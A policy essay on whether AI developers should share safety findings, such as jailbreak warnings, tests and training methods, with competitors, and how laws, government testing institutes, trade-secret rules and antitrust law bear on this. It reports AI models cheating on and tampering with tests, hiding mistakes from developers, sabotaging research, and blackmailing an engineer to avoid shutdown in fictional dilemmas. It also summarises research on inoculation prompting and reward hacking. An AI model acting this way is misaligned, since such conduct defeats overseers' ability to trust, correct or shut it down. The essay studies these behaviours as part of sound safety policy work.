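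A numerical threshold would be clearer, but easier to avoid. Suppose the law covers any method that at least halves a model's rate of cheating on an official test. A company whose model cheats in 16% of runs makes four changes over a few months, and each removes a quarter of the remaining cheating. The rate falls to 12%, 9%, 6.75%, and then about 5%. The company has removed more than two-thirds of the cheating, but no single change halved the rate, so it doesn't have to share any of them. This could happen without any intent to avoid the law, since a lot of research progresses in small steps. The law could instead count all the improvements made in a year, but the company would then have to share almost everything its safety researchers did.

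Either the developer or an outsider has to decide whether a method qualifies. The developer finds out first and knows the most, but has an obvious reason to say it doesn't. A regulator can't rule on research it has never seen, and METR found it hard to learn much about training even from companies that had agreed to take part in its study. Employees might be the best check. Some state laws already protect staff who report serious dangers, and a law requiring developers to share could extend that protection to staff who report a safety method their employer is withholding.

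Deadlines have a similar problem. California gives a large developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, but researchers usually become confident in a method gradually, so there is no clear date to count from. An early deadline would spread ideas that don't work, while a late one could leave rivals' models unprotected for months. The period could start when a company first releases a model trained with the method. Auditors could check that date fairly easily, and by then the company presumably believes the method works. The company would also have some time to benefit from its discovery before its rivals had it.

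A law could define the recipients by the computing power they use, as California's SB 53 does for the companies it regulates. That would include xAI and possibly DeepSeek, but the US Congress is very unlikely to order American companies to send their training methods to a Chinese competitor. A US duty to share would therefore probably leave out some of the companies whose models most need improvement. The law might also need to bar companies with poor protection against theft from receiving other companies' methods.

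Paying companies for safety findings they must share has a precedent in REACH, the European Union's chemicals law. Companies that register the same substance must share the results of safety tests on vertebrate animals, and if they can't agree on how to divide the cost, they split it equally. Payment for a training method would be harder to set, because the method may be worth far more than its discoverer spent on it, while the cost of an animal test is documented.

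The two-firm model of d'Aspremont and Jacquemin gives a rough idea of how large the penalty would have to be. With the same numbers as before, each firm earns 16.3 when both share everything. If one firm secretly withholds its research while still receiving the other's, and neither changes how much research it does, the cheat earns 20.6 and the honest firm earns 9.1. Cheating is therefore worth 4.3. If regulators catch one cheat in ten, the fine has to be more than 43 to deter it, which is over twice the cheat's entire profit. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a frontier developer. A duty to share would need much larger fines or a much better chance of catching offenders.

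### Complying without sharing

The training method in Case C stops test tampering and also pleases customers. A company that had found it could obey a sharing duty in several ways while giving its rivals very little.

When a safety method also improves the product, a company could accurately record it as capability research, which the duty to share doesn't cover. If the law also covered methods that serve both purposes, it would apply to much of ordinary product development, because almost any change that makes a model more reliable also makes it somewhat safer.

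If the company has to disclose the method, it can describe the method accurately but leave out the details that make it work. It might disclose that the new reward gives no credit for a solution if the model edited the tests. A rival's engineers may well have tried that already. They would need to know which examples the company used, how it detected subtler forms of tampering, how strongly it weighted the penalty, and which obvious version made the model refuse difficult tasks. The company could truthfully say that it had described its method, and a regulator would need to train a model to show that the description was inadequate.

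The company could also get around the duty to share by disclosing the method on the last permitted day, after its researchers have moved on to a better one. Or it could send its rivals thousands of pages of safety findings every month without indicating which page matters.

A well-drafted law could close some of these gaps. It could require a description good enough for a competent team to reproduce the result, as patent law does, and make the company answer questions for a few months. An independent laboratory could try to reproduce the result before the company received credit for complying. These measures would probably work for a simple technique, but less well for one that depends on the company's own data and earlier training, where even an honest company might not know why the method works.

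American law has a precedent for forcing a company to let rivals use a protective technology. Under the Clean Air Act, if a company can't meet certain emission standards without a competitor's patented invention, and has no reasonable alternative, a court can order the competitor to license it on reasonable terms. The court must also find that a refusal could seriously reduce competition. But patents are public, so the company seeking the license already knows how the invention works and needs only permission to use it. A developer seeking a rival's AI training method needs the knowledge itself, and it is much harder for a court to make a company explain something well.

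### Who has proposed a duty

Few proposals would create a sharing duty in this strict sense. Most published proposals from think tanks, companies and legislators would have developers report incidents or risks, usually to a government.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is a detailed proposal for a clearinghouse. A developer that discovered a dangerous ability in its model, such as finding serious software flaws, would report it to a government coordinator, who would pass the report to agencies and companies that could prepare a defence. Those companies might include a rival developer, which would be warned of the danger but would not be given the reporting developer's safety methods.

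*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), by Noam Kolt, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, comes a little closer. It proposes that developers report safety-critical information to government and to others in the industry, partly so that other developers can manage their own risks better. Again, this is mainly information about danger. The LessWrong post on closed-door research deals most directly with remedies, but its auditors would only certify whether a company shares its critical safety research, not order it to share.

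OpenAI's plan for federal regulation, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), would require developers to assess severe risks, hire outside auditors and report critical safety incidents. They would also give the government measurements of recursive self-improvement, meaning how far AI is speeding up the development of AI. For sharing between developers, the plan proposes only "legal certainty" that they may exchange threat intelligence, evaluation methods, lessons from incidents and best practices.

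That permission would cover Case A and, unlike the Forum's agreement, would clearly cover the test in Case B. "Best practices" might be read to include Case C. But companies wouldn't have to share any of these things, and could remove trade secrets from the safety reports they publish. The duty to report incidents would apply only to deployed models, so if the newest model in Case B hid its mistakes before release, the company wouldn't have to report it.

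Legislators' reluctance to impose a duty to share is more informative than a company's predictable preference for a right to share, because several legislators have been willing to impose other obligations that companies dislike. In September 2025 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to give the US Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request. Developers that deployed a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. This requirement would be far more intrusive than having to hand over one training method, but the bill would not give competitors any of the material.

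### What current rules require

In September 2026, the sponsors of frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois issued a joint statement about recent incidents in which AI agents cheated on tests and hacked real companies. They called this behaviour a warning shot (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). Yet neither the California law nor the New York law requires a developer that has such an incident to warn other developers.

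California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report incidents, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The office can pass incident reports to other parts of government. From 2027 it will also publish an anonymous annual summary, which rivals can read, though possibly a year after the incident.

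The law's definition of a critical safety incident would exclude all three cases, so developers wouldn't have to report them even to the government. A jailbreak doesn't qualify if the company's own staff discover it and it has harmed nobody. A model that deceives its developer can qualify, but not if it does so in a test designed to bring out that behaviour, which rules out Case B. The method in Case C isn't an incident.

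SB 53 was a compromise reached after California's governor vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Critics disliked SB 1047's new liability for harms, its requirement that developers be able to shut down their models, and its rules for identifying cloud-computing customers. Even that bill, which the industry fought hard, did not require developers to share safety methods with competitors.

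New York's RAISE Act is similar but has a shorter deadline, requiring developers to report an incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it happened. Developers can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one.

In the European Union, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code's safety chapter requires developers to send the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, and to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. None of the chapter's ten commitments requires developers to share findings with competitors, and the AI Office must protect the trade secrets it receives.

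The EU code could spread methods indirectly, because it requires developers to use evaluations that are at least state of the art. If one company publishes a better test, the others may have to match it. But this also gives a company a reason not to publish, since an unpublished test can't raise the standard everyone must meet.

The bill from US Senators Banks and Schiff would make sharing threat information legally safer but would not require it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026, sets out four layers of control, according to Mascellino: monitoring by the company, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. All four examine the company from within or on its behalf, and none passes anything to a competitor.

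The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. These meetings are the part of the Accord most likely to spread safety methods, and they have an advantage over the Forum because xAI signed the Accord. But a company can attend them without revealing anything. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summarised the terms similarly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

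The Accord is weaker on sharing than the promises companies made to President Biden three years earlier. The Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* records that seven companies committed in July 2023 to share information between organisations about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Eight more joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Those promises were also voluntary and covered warnings more than remedies, but unlike the Accord, they explicitly mentioned sharing.

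Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while Google and Meta did not. If companies keep this promise, their warnings could reach rivals, but it does not require them to share safety methods.

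| Instrument | What developers disclose | Who receives it | Must anything reach a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, critical incidents, summaries of internal risks | Public and state officials | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety framework, incidents | Public and state officials | No |
| EU code of practice | Safety framework, model reports, serious incidents | EU AI Office, with some summaries for the public | No |
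| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Code, data and model weights on request | US Department of Energy | No |
| Banks–Schiff bill | Threat information, if they choose | Other AI companies | No |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Risk assessments, incidents, measurements of self-improvement | Government and the public | No |
| White House Accord | Results of internal checks and audits | The company's own board | No, but companies promise to meet |
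| Paris Call | Alerts about serious incidents | Presumably other signatories | A warning, by voluntary promise |

### The government testing institutes

A government that wanted a clearinghouse for AI safety would probably start with the institutes that already test models. The main ones in the US and Britain are the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the AI Security Institute, respectively. Neither is a regulator, and both have examined models from competing companies, so they can notice when one company has solved a problem that another still has.

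Government testing institutes are already well suited to Case A. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could combine to take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Each institute told the company whose model it had tested what it had found. To become a clearinghouse, an institute would also have to try the same attack on other companies' models and have permission to warn those companies.

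For Case B, the British institute could use Inspect, its free software framework for building and running tests, which researchers in many organisations use. A developer could submit its test in that format, and the institute could run it on every company's models without giving the companies a copy. This would also reduce the risk that the test ends up in a later model's training data.

OpenAI's blueprint would greatly expand CAISI's role. Once the centre had enough staff and expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but couldn't block a release, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed a legal deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that such a requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every new model.

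This is a fair criticism of CAISI as a safety check, but having little power is an advantage for a clearinghouse. Pilots report safety problems to NASA because it can't take away their licences, and a company may likewise tell CAISI more if CAISI can't stop its next product. A government that wants both a strong regulator and a frank exchange of information should probably put them in separate bodies.

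CAISI's power to recommend safeguards might also spread methods between companies unintentionally. An evaluator who has seen how four companies stop their models from cheating will find it hard to ignore that knowledge when advising a fifth. If the advice is good, it will come partly from the fifth company's competitors, who would have reason to object and might then show CAISI less. A rule could let evaluators recommend a method only if its owner agreed or if two companies had discovered it independently. In the second case, each company would lose less of an advantage through disclosure, because the other already had the method.

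Secrecy is also a problem. Nolan reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies at the August 2026 White House meeting that led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. The government kept the framework private, which made smaller developers unhappy. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it. A clearinghouse has good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, but none to hide its rules on who may join and who receives what. Without knowing these rules, a small developer can't tell whether it would get a warning.

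Neither institute can easily handle Case C, because checking the method means training a model with it, and a result on a small model may not hold for a large one. Governments can avoid this difficulty for some research by funding it themselves. In July 2025 the British institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside research on keeping advanced AI under control. When researchers publish the work such a fund supports, every developer can use it, and no company has to give up a secret. But this doesn't release anything that companies already have, and outside researchers can seldom run experiments on the largest models, even though those experiments are likely to produce some of the most useful methods.

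## Whether sharing gives away competitive advantage

A developer might have three objections to giving its rivals a safety method:

1. The method may make the recipients' products better.
2. An explanation of the method may reveal how the developer trains its models.
3. The recipients save the money that the developer spent on finding the method.

Developers may object to sharing a safety technique because it was expensive to develop or because it attracts customers, but the two objections don't always apply to the same technique. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens can be expensive to build and worth nothing to most customers, while a small change in training may cost little to find and attract many subscribers.

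The objections are all weak for the jailbreak in Case A. Blocking the pattern doesn't make a rival's model better at writing code, the pattern contains nothing about the sender's training, and finding it may have taken only a few days.

The test in Case B is worth more. Inventing realistic situations in which a model can hide a mistake may take skilled people weeks or months, and the recipient gets them without doing that work. The recipient may also be able to infer from them some of the tasks the sender trains on. The test doesn't improve a model by itself, but customers would rather have a coding model that admits its failures, so a rival that acts on the results could end up with a better product.

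All three objections apply to the training method in Case C. Customers like it, the company can't explain it properly without describing how it rewards its models, and a rival that receives it can skip the company's failed attempts.

However, the money a rival saves isn't in itself a loss to the sender. The sender loses if the rival spends the savings on competing with it or, as in the free-rider model, sees less reason to pay for the next discovery. Sharing also shortens the sender's lead only by the time the rival would have needed to find the method itself, which could be three weeks or three years.

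### How a safety method became a commercial one

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei, developed it in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games. They wanted a way to teach a system goals that are hard to write down.

Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3, which was good at continuing a piece of text but often ignored what the user wanted. They worked in three steps:

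1. About 40 contractors helped write examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt. A second model, called a reward model, learned from 33,000 prompts to predict which answer they would prefer.
3. GPT-3 answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training adjusted GPT-3 to earn higher scores.

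The researchers called the result InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarising a document, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But it showed no improvement on tests of bias, and when someone asked it for toxic text, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

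The reinforcement learning for the largest version of InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training. With less than 2% as much computing, OpenAI had made its model more useful to customers than a hundredfold increase in size would have. Ouyang and colleagues presented this as good news for alignment research, but it was also commercially attractive. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and launched it in November 2022.

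"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" warns that developers might not adopt a safety method with a high alignment tax, meaning any loss of ability that the method causes. The researchers' first version did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, but they recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training text back in. RLHF spread because its tax was low and its commercial benefit was large. This complicates the objection to sharing dual-use methods, because the commercial value that makes a company reluctant to give a method away also makes its rivals likely to use it. A company loses little by sharing a purely protective method, but its rivals can easily ignore it.

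OpenAI's InstructGPT paper described the three training steps, the number of prompts, how the contractors were chosen and the amount of computing used. OpenAI kept its customers' prompts and the contractors' answers private. Eight months later it still launched ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot in the world, so the method was evidently not its only advantage. Publishing the method may still have made OpenAI's competitors stronger than they would otherwise have been. Some of the know-how would have reached them anyway, since Jan Leike, who helped lead the InstructGPT team, and Amanda Askell, a co-author of the paper, both later worked on alignment at Anthropic.

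### A published method against cheating

The published technique most similar to Case C is inoculation prompting. Suppose a company wants to train a coding model on a large set of solutions, some of which cheat by working only on the visible test. Finding and removing the cheats may be too expensive. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, a team that included Anthropic researchers, kept such solutions in the training data but added an explicit request to cheat to each problem. They removed the request after training, and the model cheated less because it had learned to cheat when asked.

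Researchers tested this on Qwen 2, a small open model, using training data in which every solution was a cheat. They checked its answers against the visible test and two hidden ones. Models trained with the added request cheated less and solved more problems correctly than a model trained without it. With two of the four wordings tested, the model did better than it had before this training. The method is therefore dual-use to a small degree. It also reduced flattery, abusive replies and reliance on misleading patterns in three other experiments.

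In the experiment on flattery, changing "Behave" to "Respond" in the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made the method much less effective. A rival that received only a general description could easily have picked the wrong verb. But Wichers and colleagues published their code and the exact wordings, so a competitor could repeat the experiment.

Even so, the publication reveals almost nothing about how Anthropic trains Claude. The experiments used small open models and only one kind of training, in which the model imitates examples. A company can therefore sometimes avoid revealing its training process by demonstrating a method on someone else's model, but then outsiders don't learn whether the method works on a frontier model.

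Anthropic would have gained little by keeping the method secret, because Tan, Woodruff and colleagues found it independently and published it the same month in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They worked mainly at universities and a non-profit, and ran many of their experiments through OpenAI's public service for customising GPT-4.1. In one, they trained the model on Spanish answers in capital letters, adding an instruction that it always speaks Spanish. Without that instruction, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. A simple idea that outsiders can test for a modest sum won't stay exclusive for long, though one that needs experiments on the largest models might.

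Publication also brought free improvements and criticism. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a version of the method that works at an earlier stage of training. After further training on risky advice, an unprotected model gave misaligned answers 49% of the time on familiar questions and 41% on less familiar ones. The protected model's rates were 21% and 17%. The original method still did better on the familiar questions. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that versions of GPT-4.1 with this protection still misbehaved under certain instructions, including some harmless ones. An inventor that had told only three or four rivals would probably have learned of this weakness later.

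### A method from a frontier company's own training

Anthropic revealed more about its production models in May 2026. A year earlier, it had tested models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of trials, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, but no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in that test.

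*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the same work, explains how the researchers achieved this. They concluded that Claude 4's alignment training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations and had not taught it how to behave as an agent using tools. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often it resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

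- Training on about 10,000 examples of a model resisting similar temptations reduced the average rate only from 22% to 15%.
- When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%.
- In a third dataset the user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. This worked as well as a set of temptation examples 28 times its size.

To make the advice dataset, Claude wrote a dilemma based on part of its constitution (Anthropic's published statement of how Claude should behave), improved the dilemma, answered it, and then rewrote the answer to fit the constitution better. Rewriting the answer mattered most, since the rate was 19% without that step and about 1% with it. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

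Kutasov and colleagues disclose each step, the size of the datasets, many of the actual prompts, and even a list of common names that Claude should avoid in the documents it writes. A competitor could write its own constitution and build a similar dataset. But they don't supply the full datasets, and they only mention "more prosaic improvements" to Anthropic's training data, tasks and rewards. A rival would learn the most about how Claude became good at coding from what they left out.

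The researchers hope other companies will apply the techniques, but they warn that the results may depend on undocumented details of Anthropic's systems. They also say they don't believe the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating. The method in Case C does prevent this, and it would be harder to explain without describing the rewards.

Both publications show that a company can describe a working safety method in detail and still keep most of its commercial secrets. They don't show that this is true of every method, because companies choose what to publish and presumably start with the methods that are least commercially sensitive.

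### Advances with little competitive value

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda that grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants, argues that certain safety advances offer "minimal competitive edge" and that developers would gain by sharing them widely. Its examples are verification mechanisms, risk-management standards, risk evaluations, and thresholds for deciding when a risk is too high. A verification mechanism is a way to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it, without relying on the company's word. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI contributed to the agenda in a personal capacity.

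The agenda draws on *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), in which Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues looked at cooperation between countries such as the United States and China. They asked whether each kind of work would advance dangerous capabilities, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information or create an opening for sabotage. They judged that cooperating on verification and shared standards would be easier than cooperating on evaluations and shared infrastructure.

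The two documents seem to disagree about evaluations, perhaps because they discuss cooperation between different parties. A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may contain information that one government wouldn't give another. Two American companies that already work with the same government would have less reason to worry about sharing such a test, provided they kept it secure.

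Bucknall and colleagues also point to the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It could do so because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Similarly, an AI company can easily share a safety method if it can separate the method from the rest of its system.

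A company should also check how much a method helps its product. The most direct way is to train a model with and without the method, then compare the two versions on both safety tests and ordinary work. The choice of safety test matters. *Safetywashing* (2024) measured how closely scores on common safety tests follow models' general ability, and treats a high correlation as a sign that a test largely measures ability. If a method raises scores only on tests like these, it may be a product improvement labelled as safety. However, a low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good.

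The table shows how the three objections apply to different kinds of safety advance. The ratings are rough judgements, and a particular method could easily be an exception.

| Kind of advance | Improves a rival's product | Reveals the sender's training | Saves a rival money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak warnings (Case A) | No | No | A little |
| Risk thresholds and standards | No | Hardly | A little |
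| Verification mechanisms | No | Hardly, unless inspectors see too much | Some |
| Tests (Case B) | Indirectly | A little | Yes |
| Filters and monitoring | Slightly, if they cause fewer false alarms | A little | Yes |
| Training on ethical reasoning | Slightly | Some | Yes |
| Changes to rewards (Case C) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Singapore Consensus is probably right about the advances it lists, but the list leaves out the methods companies are most reluctant to share. Standards are safe to share partly because, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, they mostly record what everyone involved already knows. They might make a careless company behave better, but a competent one is unlikely to learn anything new from them.

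### Ways to share less than everything

A company could give its rivals tests and keep its training methods to itself. That protects everything in Case C, and a rival that fails a test at least knows what to work on. But a rival under pressure may just train its model to pass. Anthropic did something similar when it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on temptations like those in its blackmail test. The model's blackmail rate fell nearly to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training removes little of the misalignment and makes it harder to detect. A company that shares a test should therefore hold back part of it, or let someone else run it, and explain which quick fixes didn't work.

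Another option is to delay sharing. Anthropic used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model from Claude Opus 4.5, which it released in November 2025, and published them more than five months later. The delay may just have been the time it took to write them up, but it still gave Anthropic a head start. During such a delay, rivals' models go without the protection, and in a fast-moving field the method may be out of date by the time it is shared. A delay of a few months seems tolerable for a dual-use method that reduces everyday cheating, but even a week would be hard to defend for a jailbreak that yields instructions for a pathogen.

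A company might also license the method to a rival. Suppose the method in Case C would earn the rival an extra $50 million, and the inventor would lose $30 million because some of its customers would leave. Any fee between those figures would make both companies better off. If the inventor would lose $60 million, no fee would benefit both, even if the public would be much safer. The inventor could lose more than the rival gains if the rival had to cut its prices to win the customers. A government could pay the difference, since the public gets a benefit that neither company counts. Without a subsidy, licensing protects the inventor's income but leaves out companies that can't afford the fee or don't care enough about safety to pay it.

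Selling a safety method also raises a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Buyers can't tell what information is worth until they know it, and once they know it they have no reason to pay. A neutral team could test the method under a confidentiality agreement and tell possible buyers how well it works. It could also examine a buyer's own methods and report if the company already has something just as good, which would make the sale unnecessary.

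The neutral team keeps the secret from rivals unless its own members leak it. Reuters reported that one precaution under discussion is to have a company's employees watch outside evaluators as they work. That might reassure the company, but evaluators would find it harder to speak freely with its researchers. The Singapore Consensus recommends research on secure systems that would allow thorough evaluation while protecting intellectual property. Such systems would help more with testing a finished model than with evaluating a training method, because the team has to understand a method to judge it. If no sale follows, rivals learn that a remedy exists but nothing about how to build it.

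Finally, a company could share the tools it uses to look for safety methods. In August 2026 Anthropic released the software that its AI agents had used to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, so that others could use it to align their own models, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. A rival can run such a tool on its own model without seeing Claude's training data. Sharing the tool also avoids some of the trouble of transferring a method between companies, because the tool searches for a method that works on the recipient's model. But the recipient has to pay for the search and may find nothing. Anthropic hadn't tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

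Sharing tools also carries risks. Software that runs hundreds of experiments to make a model more honest might also make it better at coding. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner could hide a backdoor in shared infrastructure. They suggest developing verification software in the open and paying people to find flaws, and the same precautions would suit most shared tools.

### Trade secrets and the Takings Clause

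A law that compels companies to share a method has to deal with their property rights. AI companies rely heavily on trade secrets, which the law protects only while their owners keep them confidential. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that other forms of protection often don't fit. The numbers that make up a trained model come from a mathematical process and lack the human authorship that copyright requires. Patents don't cover abstract ideas, and much of the progress in AI comes from better data, more computing power and practical know-how.

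A company that shares a trade secret with its rivals under a confidentiality agreement can still keep it from everyone else. But a careless recipient could end the secrecy for all of them by letting it become public. Trade-secret law also doesn't stop a rival from discovering the same thing independently, as two teams did with inoculation prompting.

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property under this rule. The case was unusually close to a sharing duty, because Monsanto had submitted pesticide data to the Environmental Protection Agency, which used companies' data when it considered competitors' applications. The Court held that this use required compensation where the law had guaranteed that the data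 would stay secret. It also accepted that sparing competitors from repeating research could be a public use. The Constitution therefore probably allows a sharing duty, but developers may be owed compensation.

Musser found only one case in which a court struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. Massachusetts had tried to make tobacco companies disclose their ingredients, and two appeal judges ruled against the state for different reasons. One thought that publishing a secret destroys the property completely and is therefore a taking in itself. The other applied a more flexible test that weighs how much value the owner loses, whether the rule upsets reasonable investment expectations, and how much it resembles an outright seizure.

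The argument about complete destruction would be weaker against a duty to tell only a few rivals in confidence, because the company could still use the method and keep it from everyone else. The outcome of the flexible test is harder to predict. In Case C the company could lose a lot of money, and forcing it to hand its method to competitors looks rather like a seizure. The company's expectations would count for less if the law was already in force when it began the research.

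xAI is suing to block a milder rule, California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a general description of their training data. xAI argued that this "hands competitors a roadmap" to how it builds its models, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the judge accepted that details of datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but found xAI's account of its own datasets too general and abstract. xAI appealed.

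LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had meanwhile published their own descriptions. The law firm Jones Walker thinks this hurts xAI's case, since xAI now has to explain why it can't do what similar companies did. The firm also points out that AB 2013 covers systems that companies built before the law existed, which strengthens the complaint about unfair surprise. A sharing duty could avoid that complaint by covering only later discoveries. But California's success so far is weak evidence about Case C, because a useful account of a training method would have to be much more detailed than a summary of data sources.

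Payment is the most promising answer to the constitutional objection. The Massachusetts law had no procedure for compensating the tobacco companies, but in the Monsanto case the Supreme Court approved a system in which an arbitrator first valued the data and the courts were a last resort. Musser recommends including a similar system in AI disclosure laws, which would make courts less likely to strike down the whole law. Under a sharing duty, the recipients could pay the inventor a fee, with an arbitrator setting the amount if they can't agree.

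American courts generally base compensation on what the owner loses, not on what the recipient gains. Suppose the method in Case C brings its inventor an extra $20 million a month for as long as no rival has it. If the arbitrator decides that rivals would have found it within four months, the inventor's loss is at most $80 million, or $20 million for each of four recipients. If they would have needed two years, the loss is up to $480 million. The dispute would therefore be mostly about how long the lead would have lasted, and the inventor would have reason to overstate it and the recipients to understate it.

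Musser notes that the government can take property without compensation in some emergencies, and that states have traditionally had more freedom when they protect public health. Those exceptions would fit an urgent warning about a pathogen jailbreak much better than they would fit a method for making a coding model more honest.

Musser suggests that lawmakers consider numerical performance standards, which don't require a company to disclose how it meets them. For example, a law might allow a coding model to cheat in no more than 5% of runs on an official test. A company whose model cheats in half of its runs would then have a strong reason to buy a better method from a competitor.

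## Antitrust law and cooperation on safety

Developers have to talk to each other to buy a competitor's method or warn a competitor about a jailbreak, and antitrust law makes some of those conversations risky. Suppose engineers from two companies are comparing safety tests, and one mentions that her company's next model won't be ready until March. The other company now knows that it can postpone its own release, or keep its prices up until then, without losing customers. Customers may wait longer or pay more as a result, even though neither company has promised anything.

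A rival learns nothing of this kind from the jailbreak in Case A. The risk grows when companies discuss unreleased models, because rivals can use test results to estimate how good a model is and when it will be ready.

### How courts judge agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the most important US law on this subject, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, including those to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output, as illegal per se, which means the companies' reasons don't matter. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, asking whether the agreement helps competition more than it harms it.

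Safety arguments carry less weight under the rule of reason than one might expect. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) discusses a 1978 case in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A developer therefore has a stronger defense if it argues that sharing safety breakthroughs gives customers a better product than if it argues that competition is too dangerous.

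The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce antitrust law, and the Justice Department can also bring criminal charges. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue, and a private plaintiff who wins usually receives three times the loss. If two developers agreed to hold back a cheaper model for six months, and a court found that this cost each of 5 million subscribers $4 a month, the loss would be $120 million and the companies would owe $360 million.

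### Publishing, warning, joint research and slowing down

A company that decides on its own to publish a safety method or slow down runs almost no risk under Section 1, because it has made no agreement.

Exchanging threat information usually involves some agreement, but a court would probably judge the exchange under the rule of reason and approve it. Cybersecurity provides a precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC jointly declared that antitrust law shouldn't block legitimate sharing of cyber threat information, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

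Joint safety research falls under the rule of reason. The antitrust risk would increase if the partners agreed to give up their separate research or used the project to discuss prices and release dates.

An agreement to slow development is the most dangerous of the four, because a court could see it as an agreement to restrict output. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in 2023 under which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities would pause work on it, and other developers would pause work on similar models. Felstead examines four versions:

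- Each company decides for itself whether to pause. This raises little concern, but rivals may not follow.
- The companies sign a contract to pause. A court might condemn this as illegal per se.
- Each company separately hires the same auditor and promises to pause when the auditor says so. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.
- The law requires the pause. This doesn't violate antitrust law.

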